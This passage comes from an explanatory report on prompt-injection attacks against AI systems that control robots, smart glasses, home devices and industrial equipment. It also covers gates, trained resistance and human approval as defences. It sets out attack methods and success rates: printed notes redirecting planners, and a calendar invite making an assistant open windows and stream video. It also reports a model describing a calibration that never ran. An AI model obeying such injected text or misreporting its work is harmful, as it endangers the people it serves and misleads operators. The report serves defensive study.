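Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's reasoning for contradictions, such as a description of flowing blood followed by a verdict of no bleeding. But when they asked o4-mini-high to reason step by step about attacked clips, it judged the flow of blood correctly in 37% of them and gave the right verdict in 37%. A monitor might often have found no contradiction, because the wrong description matched the wrong verdict.

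### Printed notes in front of a camera

A printed note can redirect a robot without anyone touching its software. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, using the task of sorting toy fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table with a note on it and gave a model the photo and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. The model wrote a plan for a robot arm, but no arm carried it out.

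The study tested three models with 20 attacking notes and one harmless note, in three table layouts and with three commands. Ten repeats of each combination made 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the planned item and basket matched the attacker's aim. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never produced such a plan.

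These averages are less general than the number of trials suggests. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the ten repeats add little information. Most of the variation comes from the 20 notes. Five never worked on any model, while some worked every time under certain commands. A real attacker would choose one that works, so the 27% average understates the danger from a well-chosen note.

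Samarakoon and colleagues also read the explanation that each model gave for its plan. The success rate is approximately

P(success) ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(follows the note, given that it mentions it).

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, or 27% of all trials. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned it in 24.2% of trials and followed it in only 20.7% of those, or 5% of all trials. Much of GPT-4o's resistance therefore came from not mentioning the note, which offers little protection if the next note is easier to see.

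With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded more often when the robot's command was more precise. The robot did what the attacker wanted in 21.3% of trials when the command only named the basket for a fruit, and in 41.2% when it stated the whole sorting rule. Some notes worked only when they contradicted an explicit rule.

Notes can also mislead a person who relies on a camera. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, studied smart glasses that can help visually impaired people find their way. They tested 12 models on 600 digital images and on more than 200 photos taken with Meta smart glasses in rooms where they had put up printed messages. Some messages were meant to make the model point the wearer away from an exit or hide the danger of stairs ahead.

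On the real photos, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time in both tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction, but it failed the stairs task in 61.5% of cases. Most of the percentages are consistent with 26 photos per task, so small differences between models mean little.

Distance reduced the attacks' success more than lighting or viewing angle did. Across all the tasks, Qwen3-VL-235B's failure rate fell from 66.7% when the message was 1 metre away to 28.6% at 2.5 metres. Distance gives limited protection to someone walking towards the stairs, because the camera gets closer to the message as they walk.

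### Three defences for the sorting robot

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against the same 20 notes. In the first, they told the model to ignore any text in the scene. In the second, they asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the plan followed the original command. In the third, they used text-recognition software to find and cover any writing in the photo before the model saw it.

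| Successful attacks (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Covering all text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The instruction adds almost no computation, but with the most detailed command GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. The second check slows the robot's reactions because it adds another model call to every plan. The checking model also receives the same photo as the planner, so the same note can mislead both.

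Covering the text stopped every attack in the test, but it also left the robot unable to read anything. None of the defences made the robot sort toy fruit less accurately, though that task requires no reading. A hospital robot that fetches medicines needs to read their labels, and an AI that watches the mixing tank through a camera may need to read a gauge. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it.

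Li and colleagues tried a compromise for the smart glasses, a filter that blurs only suspicious text. It finds the text in an image and uses another language model to estimate how likely each piece is to be an attack. Harmless signs stay readable, but some attacks get through. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the filter reduced the failure rate on the stairs from 100% to 15.3%.

Neither study shows how well these defences would work against an attacker who had studied them. Covering text works only if the recognition software finds it, and the selective filter relies on a language model that an attacker might also mislead.

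### A calendar invitation that operated a home

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that reached physical devices, whereas the robot study produced only a plan. The researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistants, which could read a user's calendar and email and control devices in the home. They sent the user a calendar invitation containing a prompt injection. When the user later asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and operated devices the user had not mentioned.

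Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios, all on their own accounts. Depending on the scenario, the assistant opened an apartment's windows, turned on its boiler, deleted calendar events or streamed video of the user. The assistant acted as a confused deputy for whoever sent the invitation, who needed no access to the owner's account or home network.

The researchers chose the 14 scenarios to show what was possible, so this shows that the attack works but not how often it succeeds. They also scored the threats they had analysed, using a method adapted from a car security standard, and rated 73% of them as high to critical risk. They classed turning on the boiler as a moderate safety problem and opening a window as a severe one, because a burglar could climb in. The risk also depends on each device's own limits. A boiler normally has a thermostat that still limits the temperature, but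 an ordinary window opener has nothing that checks whether anyone is home.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, before publishing them. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them on its working products. It still treated the problem as urgent, and added user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software that looks for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues lowered their risk scores to between very low and medium to account for these defences. The confirmation step protects the home only if the user reads the request before agreeing.

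### Why the rates differ so much

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, which makes it possible to compare the tests while largely holding the model constant:

| Test of GPT-4o | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer images | Increase in missed lesions | 67% |
| Smart glasses, stairs ahead | Failure to warn of the danger | 61.5% |
| Sorting robot | Plan that matched the attacker's aim | 27.0% |
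| Smart glasses, exit direction | Wrong direction, given without attributing it to the sign | 0% |

Attack success rates vary partly because the studies define success differently. Clusmann and colleagues subtracted the lesions that the model missed even without an attack. If they had counted every unsafe answer, as Lee and colleagues did, GPT-4o's rate would have been 89%. The exit test was stricter. If the model gave the wrong direction but mentioned that it came from a sign, the attack counted as a failure, because the wearer would have had a reason to doubt the answer.

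Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can adapt them. Li and colleagues tested many candidate messages on digital images, then used the most effective ones in real rooms. Samarakoon and colleagues averaged success rates over a fixed set of notes, including those that never worked. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker the most direct access, to the patient's own words, and reported some of the highest success rates.

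An attack on a model that only gives advice succeeds as soon as the model produces a wrong sentence. To operate the boiler, the assistant also had to choose the right tool, have permission to use it and send a command that the boiler accepted. An attack can fail at any of these extra steps, so how often attacks produce wrong advice is a poor guide to how often they cause wrong actions.

Newer models do not consistently resist attacks better. Most of the medical results come from models released in 2024 or 2025. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks better than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. But in the smart-glasses study, larger models were often more vulnerable. Gemini 3 Flash never failed on the stairs but gave the wrong exit direction in 53.8% of cases, more than twice the rate of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reading signs more accurately may also mean reading malicious ones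 more accurately.

### Injection rates for current frontier models

Developers of the most capable models publish some injection results in system cards, which report tests of new models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

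If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% within 24 attempts, because 1 − 0.822²⁴ is just over 0.99. The much lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that every attempt failed on some test tasks, while others were easy to attack. A contractor whose attack fails may try again with another note, so plant staff who keep and investigate failed attempts have a chance to stop the attacker before one works.

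The route an attack takes also matters for newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks rarely succeeded when typed directly into a chat, but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. The maintenance note and the calendar invitation both arrive as outside content, so a low success rate in chat is little evidence that a model would resist them.

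Newer models do not always resist prompt injection better than older ones. In an analysis published by Simula, researchers found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it. They criticised the company for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through outside content.

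According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent model. At the tank, it might therefore resist the contractor's note well but still accept the trainee's claim to have the supervisor's approval, so a good result against one route of attack does not show that the model resists the others.

None of the medical or robot experiments tested Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November. The 94.4% that Lee and colleagues found for small, older models is therefore not an estimate for a hospital that uses either Mythos model. The developers' figures do not transfer directly either, because a benchmark of office or coding tasks does not include the hospital's own documents, tools and permissions.

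### From a wrong output to physical harm

The five experiments on medical AI, the robot and smart glasses covered 24 models from six developers, and some attacks succeeded against every model. This is strong evidence that the route exists across models and kinds of input and doesn't depend on a flaw in one company's product. The calendar experiment also showed that an injection can pass through a product in everyday use and move a physical object.

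The experiments give no rate of physical harm in a plant or hospital, because they did not include the safeguards found there. For a single attempt, that rate is

P(harm) = P(injection works) × P(harmful command reaches the equipment, given that it works) × P(nothing stops the harm, given that it does).

The published success rates mostly concern the first factor. Suppose an injection makes the tank's AI request a level of 100% in 30% of attempts. If the gate in front of the PLC lets one in 100 of those requests through, and the interlock fails to prevent an overflow in one in 100 of those cases, the chance of an overflow is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 33,000. If the injection instead makes the AI move the temperature up and down within its permitted range, the gate and the interlock would not stop it. The chance of a spoiled batch could then be close to 30%, even though the model and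 the injection's success rate are the same.

The result also depends on the state of the equipment, as it does when the AI asks to open the tank's inlet valve. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, that a plan can make sense in words and still ignore force, friction or timing. A robot with a low injection rate can therefore still hurt someone while correctly following its owner's request.

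A hospital or plant could estimate the missing factors by attacking a test copy of its whole system, with the real gate and interlocks connected to simulated equipment. Bird and colleagues built a similar setup for insulin delivery, with a real glucose sensor and a simulated patient. The test would also have to include the staff who approve the AI's suggestions, because an advisory model can harm a patient only if someone acts on its advice.

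## Tests of defences placed between a model and equipment

A gate between a model and equipment can stop a harmful command only if it receives the information needed to recognise one. In November 2026, Taukoor and colleagues examined what information a safety check on typed commands to industrial controllers needs. One of their examples is a machine behind a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects when someone reaches through. An operator asks for a speed of 100 revolutions per minute. If the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, the machine may run at that speed. If something is breaking the beams, the rules require a speed of zero, so the gate must block the same request.

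### A proof about filters that read only the command

A filter that reads only the command receives identical input in the two cases. It has to give the same answer twice, and one of those answers is wrong. Guessing does not help. If the filter allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when something is breaking the beams. The expected number of correct answers across the pair is

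q + (1 − q) = 1.

The proof applies to any filter, however capable, from a list of banned words to the largest language model.

A filter can judge some other commands from their text alone. A speed above the machine's maximum is wrong whatever state the machine is in, so a filter can refuse it if it has the permitted range. Mistral 7B, a small model, refused 8 of 35 out-of-range commands before the researchers added the rules and ranges to the prompt, and 32 afterwards. A filter can also recognise a request to bypass a guard.

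Developers often screen requests with content guardrails, models that flag harmful text. Taukoor and colleagues tested two of them on 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that were harmless under normal conditions. Neither guardrail received the machine's state, so Granite Guardian 3's correct flags could not have come from checking the interlock.

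### Fifteen commands in two states each

The researchers then tested whether language models could make these decisions when they had the missing information. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair used the same command, but the equipment's state made it safe in one and unsafe in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it allowed the command in the safe case and refused it in the unsafe one.

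| Pairs answered correctly, out of 15 | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without the machine's state were luck, because the model received the same prompt twice and happened to answer differently. Three of the models improved when they received the state. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs, so its decisions depended on the state values. Llama still refused 94% of the cases it received, so as a gate it would have stopped most of the plant's work.

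Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden much of this. Given only the commands, Mistral Small refused all of them and Mistral 7B allowed all of them. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe, so the models scored 66% and 34% respectively. A buyer might have concluded that the larger Mistral Small was the better safety check, although neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones.

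The four models tested were small, open and far less capable than current frontier models. Newer models would probably score higher when given the state. The researchers wrote the commands, the states and all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real PLC program. Every state they supplied was complete and up to date, which plant operators cannot assume of their own data. No command was sent to real or simulated equipment.

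An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right. The same rules had defined the right answers, so this result is no evidence that they would keep a real machine safe. But it does suggest using ordinary code to apply the rules. Once someone has written a rule precisely enough to put in a prompt, code can apply it without the mistakes that the best of these models made in two of the 15 pairs.

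### Five motor checks at a synchrotron

A synchrotron produces intense X-rays for experiments. At the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, researchers use a language-model agent that mainly analyses data but can also move the motors that position equipment. A wrong move could waste hours of X-ray time or damage an instrument. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe how ordinary code on the motor server checks each command before sending it. The code checks

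- whether the target position is within set limits,
- whether the motor has reached a limit switch at the end of its travel,
- whether the move is larger than half the motor's range,
- whether the speed is acceptable, and
- how long a continuous movement would last.

The tests of these checks used 50 scenarios with each of four models, two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google. With the checks in place, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the same rules appeared only in the model's prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced one, including at least one with each model. In nine of those 15 trials the command was for an excessively large move, and in four it set a target outside the permitted range. Only one of the 15 was a prompt injection scenario, so the checks would be worth having even if nobody attacked the system.

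The trials used a simulated motor controller. Refusal was the right response in every scenario, so a gate that refused all commands would also have scored perfectly. The trials therefore do not show how often the checks would block a legitimate move. A scientist who needs to move a motor by 60% of its range would presumably have to do it in two steps.

APEXA also checks what the model reports. Tripathi and colleagues found that the network service between the model and its tools sometimes silently dropped a request, and the model then described the results of a calibration that had never run. APEXA now withholds any such answer unless a tool ran. A plant needs the same protection because an AI that wrongly reports a valve as closed could mislead the operator, even if every command it sent was harmless.

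### How to read a zero

Suppose unsafe commands get through a gate in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in 200 trials is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

Two hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million.

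Even the 1.5% bound may be too low for APEXA if we treat its result as a sample. Each model faced the same 50 scenarios. If the outcome depends only on the scenario, the test had 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5.8%. The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Attackers choose whatever works, so trials in which every known attack failed don't limit how often a new one could succeed.

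Tripathi and colleagues describe the zero as a property of the code rather than an estimate from sampling, because the five checks run on every motor command, whichever model sent it. Their claim therefore depends on whether the code gives the right answer for every possible input. An engineer can often prove this for a rule such as "refuse any target outside these limits", and the proof covers even commands that nobody has thought of. Trials are still useful for finding mistakes in how people assembled the system, such as a motor connected without the checks.

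Like the guarantee for the tank's gate, such a proof holds only if the limits are correct, the readings are accurate and there is no other path to the motor. The server must also run the code that the engineer verified. Engineers can inspect each of these conditions, but they cannot inspect a language model's tendency to follow instructions from unauthorised people.

Deterministic code can also be consistently wrong. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four gates and tested them on 33 command variants, each of which would have done something unauthorised. A list of permitted tools let through 27. Simple checks on the values in each command let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. A gate that allowed only what the current task required let through 1.

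The simple and the careful checks performed almost equally well against standard attacks that did not vary the form of a command. A plant that tested its gate only with these attacks could therefore install the simple version without knowing how much worse it was.

### Gates for a power grid that is already overloaded

Most gates are designed for equipment that starts in a safe state. If several lines in a power grid are overloaded, an operator may need a series of actions to relieve them, and the grid is still unsafe after the first few. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for this situation. The gate tries each proposed action on a copy of the grid simulator and allows it only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%.

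The study compared this rule with weaker and stricter ones on 24 simulated emergencies, with five runs of each. It also tested three of the rules on 120 harmful actions that shifted load onto one line while the overall figures stayed normal.

| Rule for allowing an action | Recoveries, out of 120 | Harmful shifts allowed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| It must end every overload at once | 0 | not tested |
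| The total overload must not grow noticeably | 96 | 43 |
| No new line may become overloaded | 113 | 11 |
| No new line may become overloaded, and no overload may grow much (SiLR) | 120 | 0 |

The strictest rule prevented every recovery, because no single action could end the emergency. The rule based on the total failed because the total can fall while one line's overload grows. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one line's overload nearly doubles. Zhou and colleagues prove that any gate using a single score can make this type of error, whatever its threshold.

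In a separate test, the attacker could rewrite the model's instructions and falsify the readings it received. None of 60 attacks left the grid materially worse off than if nobody had acted, and none made a failed recovery look complete. The one-sided bound used above puts the true success rate below about 5%, and the researchers' own interval extends to 6%. Some attacks were meant to stall the recovery with useless adjustments. Stalling did not count as a success, although a line that stays overloaded can be damaged.

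The researchers also prove that if the simulator predicts the grid correctly, no series of allowed actions can overload a line that was not overloaded at the start, whatever the model proposes. The guarantee is weaker for lines that are already overloaded, because the 5% allowance can compound. Over the eight steps of an episode, an overload could in principle grow by a factor of 1.05⁸, or about 1.48.

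In all these tests, the simulator that stood in for the real grid was also the one the gate used for its predictions, so the predictions were exact, which they would not be on a real grid. The guarantee also assumes that the gate's own measurements are correct, so a false data injection attack on the meters would bypass it.

### Robot rules written by a shielded model

Engineers can write down a motor's limits in advance, but it is harder to list everything that a mobile robot should not do in an unfamiliar building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses one language model to protect against another. RoboGuard's designers give it general rules, such as not harming anyone. The protecting model, which never receives the user's request, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes precise constraints,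 for example that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks them.

The researchers attacked the robot with jailbreaks, prompts that a user writes to get a model past its safety training. In simulation, the most effective jailbreaks made the unprotected robot adopt an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker had full access to its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, it allowed all ten safe tasks and blocked all 35 harmful requests, which were five wordings each of seven behaviours. Even if we count the 35 requests as independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 8.2%.

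Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking software always enforces the constraints it receives. The failures came from the model that wrote those constraints. In some trials, for instance, this model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Testing is therefore the only way to estimate RoboGuard's overall failure rate, despite the proof for the checking software. An inaccurate map would also defeat RoboGuard, because the model cannot write a constraint about a person missing from the map.

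### Training the model or enforcing limits outside it

Some AI developers focus on training models to resist injected instructions, while others assume that a model will sometimes obey them and focus on enforcing limits on its authority from outside the model.

Training has produced clear improvements. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions from more and less trusted sources. The trained model correctly resolved 95% of conflicts between a developer and a user, up from 83%. It also resisted prompt injection better on two benchmarks, although one measure of how much people preferred its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI treats text returned by tools as the least trusted, so this training should help with the contractor's note in the tank's maintenance log.

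A trained model can also resist attacks that no rule covers, and nobody has to write a policy for each plant. *ReasAlign* (2026), which proposes a training method, argues that defences outside the model are expensive to deploy because they need sophisticated policies and complex designs.

The main argument against relying on training is that attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of them with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. OpenAI calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem".

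Aljumaily and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using simulated tools and two small versions of the open model Qwen2.5. On the model's side, they did not train the models but tested less demanding measures, such as a warning in the prompt, marks around untrusted text and an injection detector. Each figure for attacks comes from 156 trials.

| Defence | Attacks carried out, smaller model (%) | Attacks carried out, larger model (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, smaller model (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, larger model (%) |
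|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 86 | 50 | 99 |
| Warning in the prompt | 65 | 55 | 59 | 100 |
| Marked text and detector | 10 | 0 | 37 | 100 |
| Gate limited to the current task | 1 | 8 | 71 | 99 |
| Gate, marked text and detector | 0 | 0 | 44 | 100 |

On the larger model, the detector and marked text stopped more attacks than the gate did. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to design one to fool the detector. The gate's result depends less on the model. The larger model proposed the attacker's command in 84% of the trials with the gate, and the gate stopped most of those commands.

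All 12 attacks that got past the gate with the larger model put a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. The gate could limit the agent's actions but could not ensure that what it wrote was true. The gate's permissions also matched the researchers' own definition of an authorised action, so part of its success comes from how they set up the test.

Few studies have tested enforcement outside the model against attackers who adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues did so with Progent, a gate that checks each tool call against written rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to exploit it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They concede that their attack may have been weak, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds defences of this kind. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours fixed boundaries in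 application code, but says that developers must test defences under sustained pressure from adaptive attackers.

For equipment, a gate and the model's own resistance to injected instructions are worth combining because they cover different failures. If an injected note leads the tank's AI to request a level of 100%, a gate can block the request however persuasive the note was. But the gate may allow every change in a harmful pattern that stays within the permitted range, which leaves the model's resistance as the main protection. The gate should provide the guarantee against the worst outcomes, since its limits do not weaken when an attacker tries again.

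OpenAI, which invests heavily in training, takes a similar position. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot fraud but expects some customers to fool them anyway, so a separate system limits the size of a refund. OpenAI says that most known attempts to extract private data from ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. When the model is fooled, other software should detect the transfer before it happens and either block it or ask the user.

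### Refusals, delays and rules to maintain

Progent's protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, because Progent used one to write and update its rules.

A gate can interfere less with a model's work than this. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the task-limited gate barely affected the larger Qwen model's work. The smaller model completed more tasks with the gate than without it, because the gate blocked its mistakes. Without any defence, it had taken an unauthorised action in 40% of ordinary runs. Adding the detector then cut the smaller model's completed tasks from 71% to 44%, so a second layer of defence can reduce completed work more than the first.

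Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the model should have done instead. ADMITBench, a framework from Misra and colleagues for judging industrial advice, accepts waiting, checking a reading or passing the decision to someone else as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. A proposed action gets an overall score only if it passes five checks, which cover the record's completeness, the evidence, the hazard, the model's authority and the physical consequences, so a good explanation cannot make up for an unsafe action. Misra and colleagues released the framework in August 2026 with rules for a chemical reactor and a distillation column but no results for any model, so for now it is only a way to collect evidence about a gate's decisions.

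Delay matters more for equipment than for office work. SiLR's check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds on one processor core, which is short compared with the time a language model needs to propose an action. RoboGuard adds a full call to a language model. At the mixing tank, the gate had to close the valve at a reading of 90% because the level could rise by half a point every second. If the gate needed three more seconds to decide, that threshold would fall to

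95 − 1 − 0.5 × (2 + 6 + 3) = 88.5%.

The tank's state can also change while the gate is deciding. Taukoor and colleagues say that a working system must make sure the decision is still valid when the equipment acts on it.

Someone also has to write the rules, and gaps in them let a model do more harm. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model behind their best gate and scored the harm from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing and 3.21 when that chance was 40%. Having a language model write the rules saves work, but RoboGuard's failures came from that step.

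Rules are easier to write for industrial commands than for emails, because a set point is a number with a known range. Many of the rules already exist as interlocks in the plant's PLCs. Taukoor and colleagues copied the filling station's rules from its PLC program into a separate file for their tests. A plant that built its gate this way would have two copies of every interlock, and an engineer who changed one would have to remember to update the other.

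## Studies of human approval and manual fallback

A gate can allow or block a command only if a written rule covers it. Designers often send the remaining commands to a person, and official guidance commonly recommends keeping a human in the loop. At the mixing tank, the AI might propose opening the inlet valve, and an operator would approve or refuse. The operator is then a trust boundary, which works only if the operator refuses harmful commands. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from studies of clinicians who received wrong advice from an AI and programmers who supervised software agents.

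### Clinicians given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. The experiments below mostly test how people respond to incorrect advice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the product was simulated. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

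| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion (%) | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A real product that made so many errors might soon lose its users' trust, so these percentages do not apply directly to a clinic. But an attacker could build trust first, for example by letting the tank's AI make sensible requests for months before it makes a harmful one.

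Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

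The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

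Some people judge the evidence correctly and still act on an AI's wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside wrong estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the model. An operator could similarly read the tank's gauge correctly and still approve the AI's command.

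### Why some studies find less automation bias

Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's recommendations carefully. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their own work.

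Experience also protected some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI reported a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI, but such a small study is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

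The order in which people receive information may matter too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists formed their own assessments before they received the AI's suggestions, and automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also asked participants to identify something themselves before they received advice, and found rates below 10% both at the US Military Academy and among the general public. These tasks differ from reading mammograms in many other ways, so the order may explain only part of the difference. The pathologists' independence was also a drawback when the AI was right, because they were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own assessments.

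People sometimes make the same error as an AI without seeing its suggestion, because difficult cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happened by generating suggestions in the background for doctors who never received them. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations if they received its suggestion and in 19 of 47 if they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and counting only the 29 errors would have exaggerated the AI's influence.

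### How users approve an agent's requests

Programming agents often ask permission before they run a command or access a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of these requests, a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). A careful user would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. To assess security, we need to know how many of the harmful requests they approve.

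In the same study's survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said there was "no way" to go through them all.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether 36 people could find hidden defects in an agent's work. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not obtain the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. A plant manager therefore cannot judge how well operators supervise an AI by asking them how confident they are.

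Users' approval habits contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run an installation script can look routine even if the script contains harmful code. Because the reports cover only incidents, we cannot use them to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm.

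*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This suits software when a user can undo a mistake, but it is riskier with equipment. If the tank is at 80% and fills by half a percentage point per second, it reaches 95% in 30 seconds. The valve takes 6 seconds to close, so an operator who is only watching has 24 seconds to notice the problem and order the valve shut.

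### Two hundred requests in a shift

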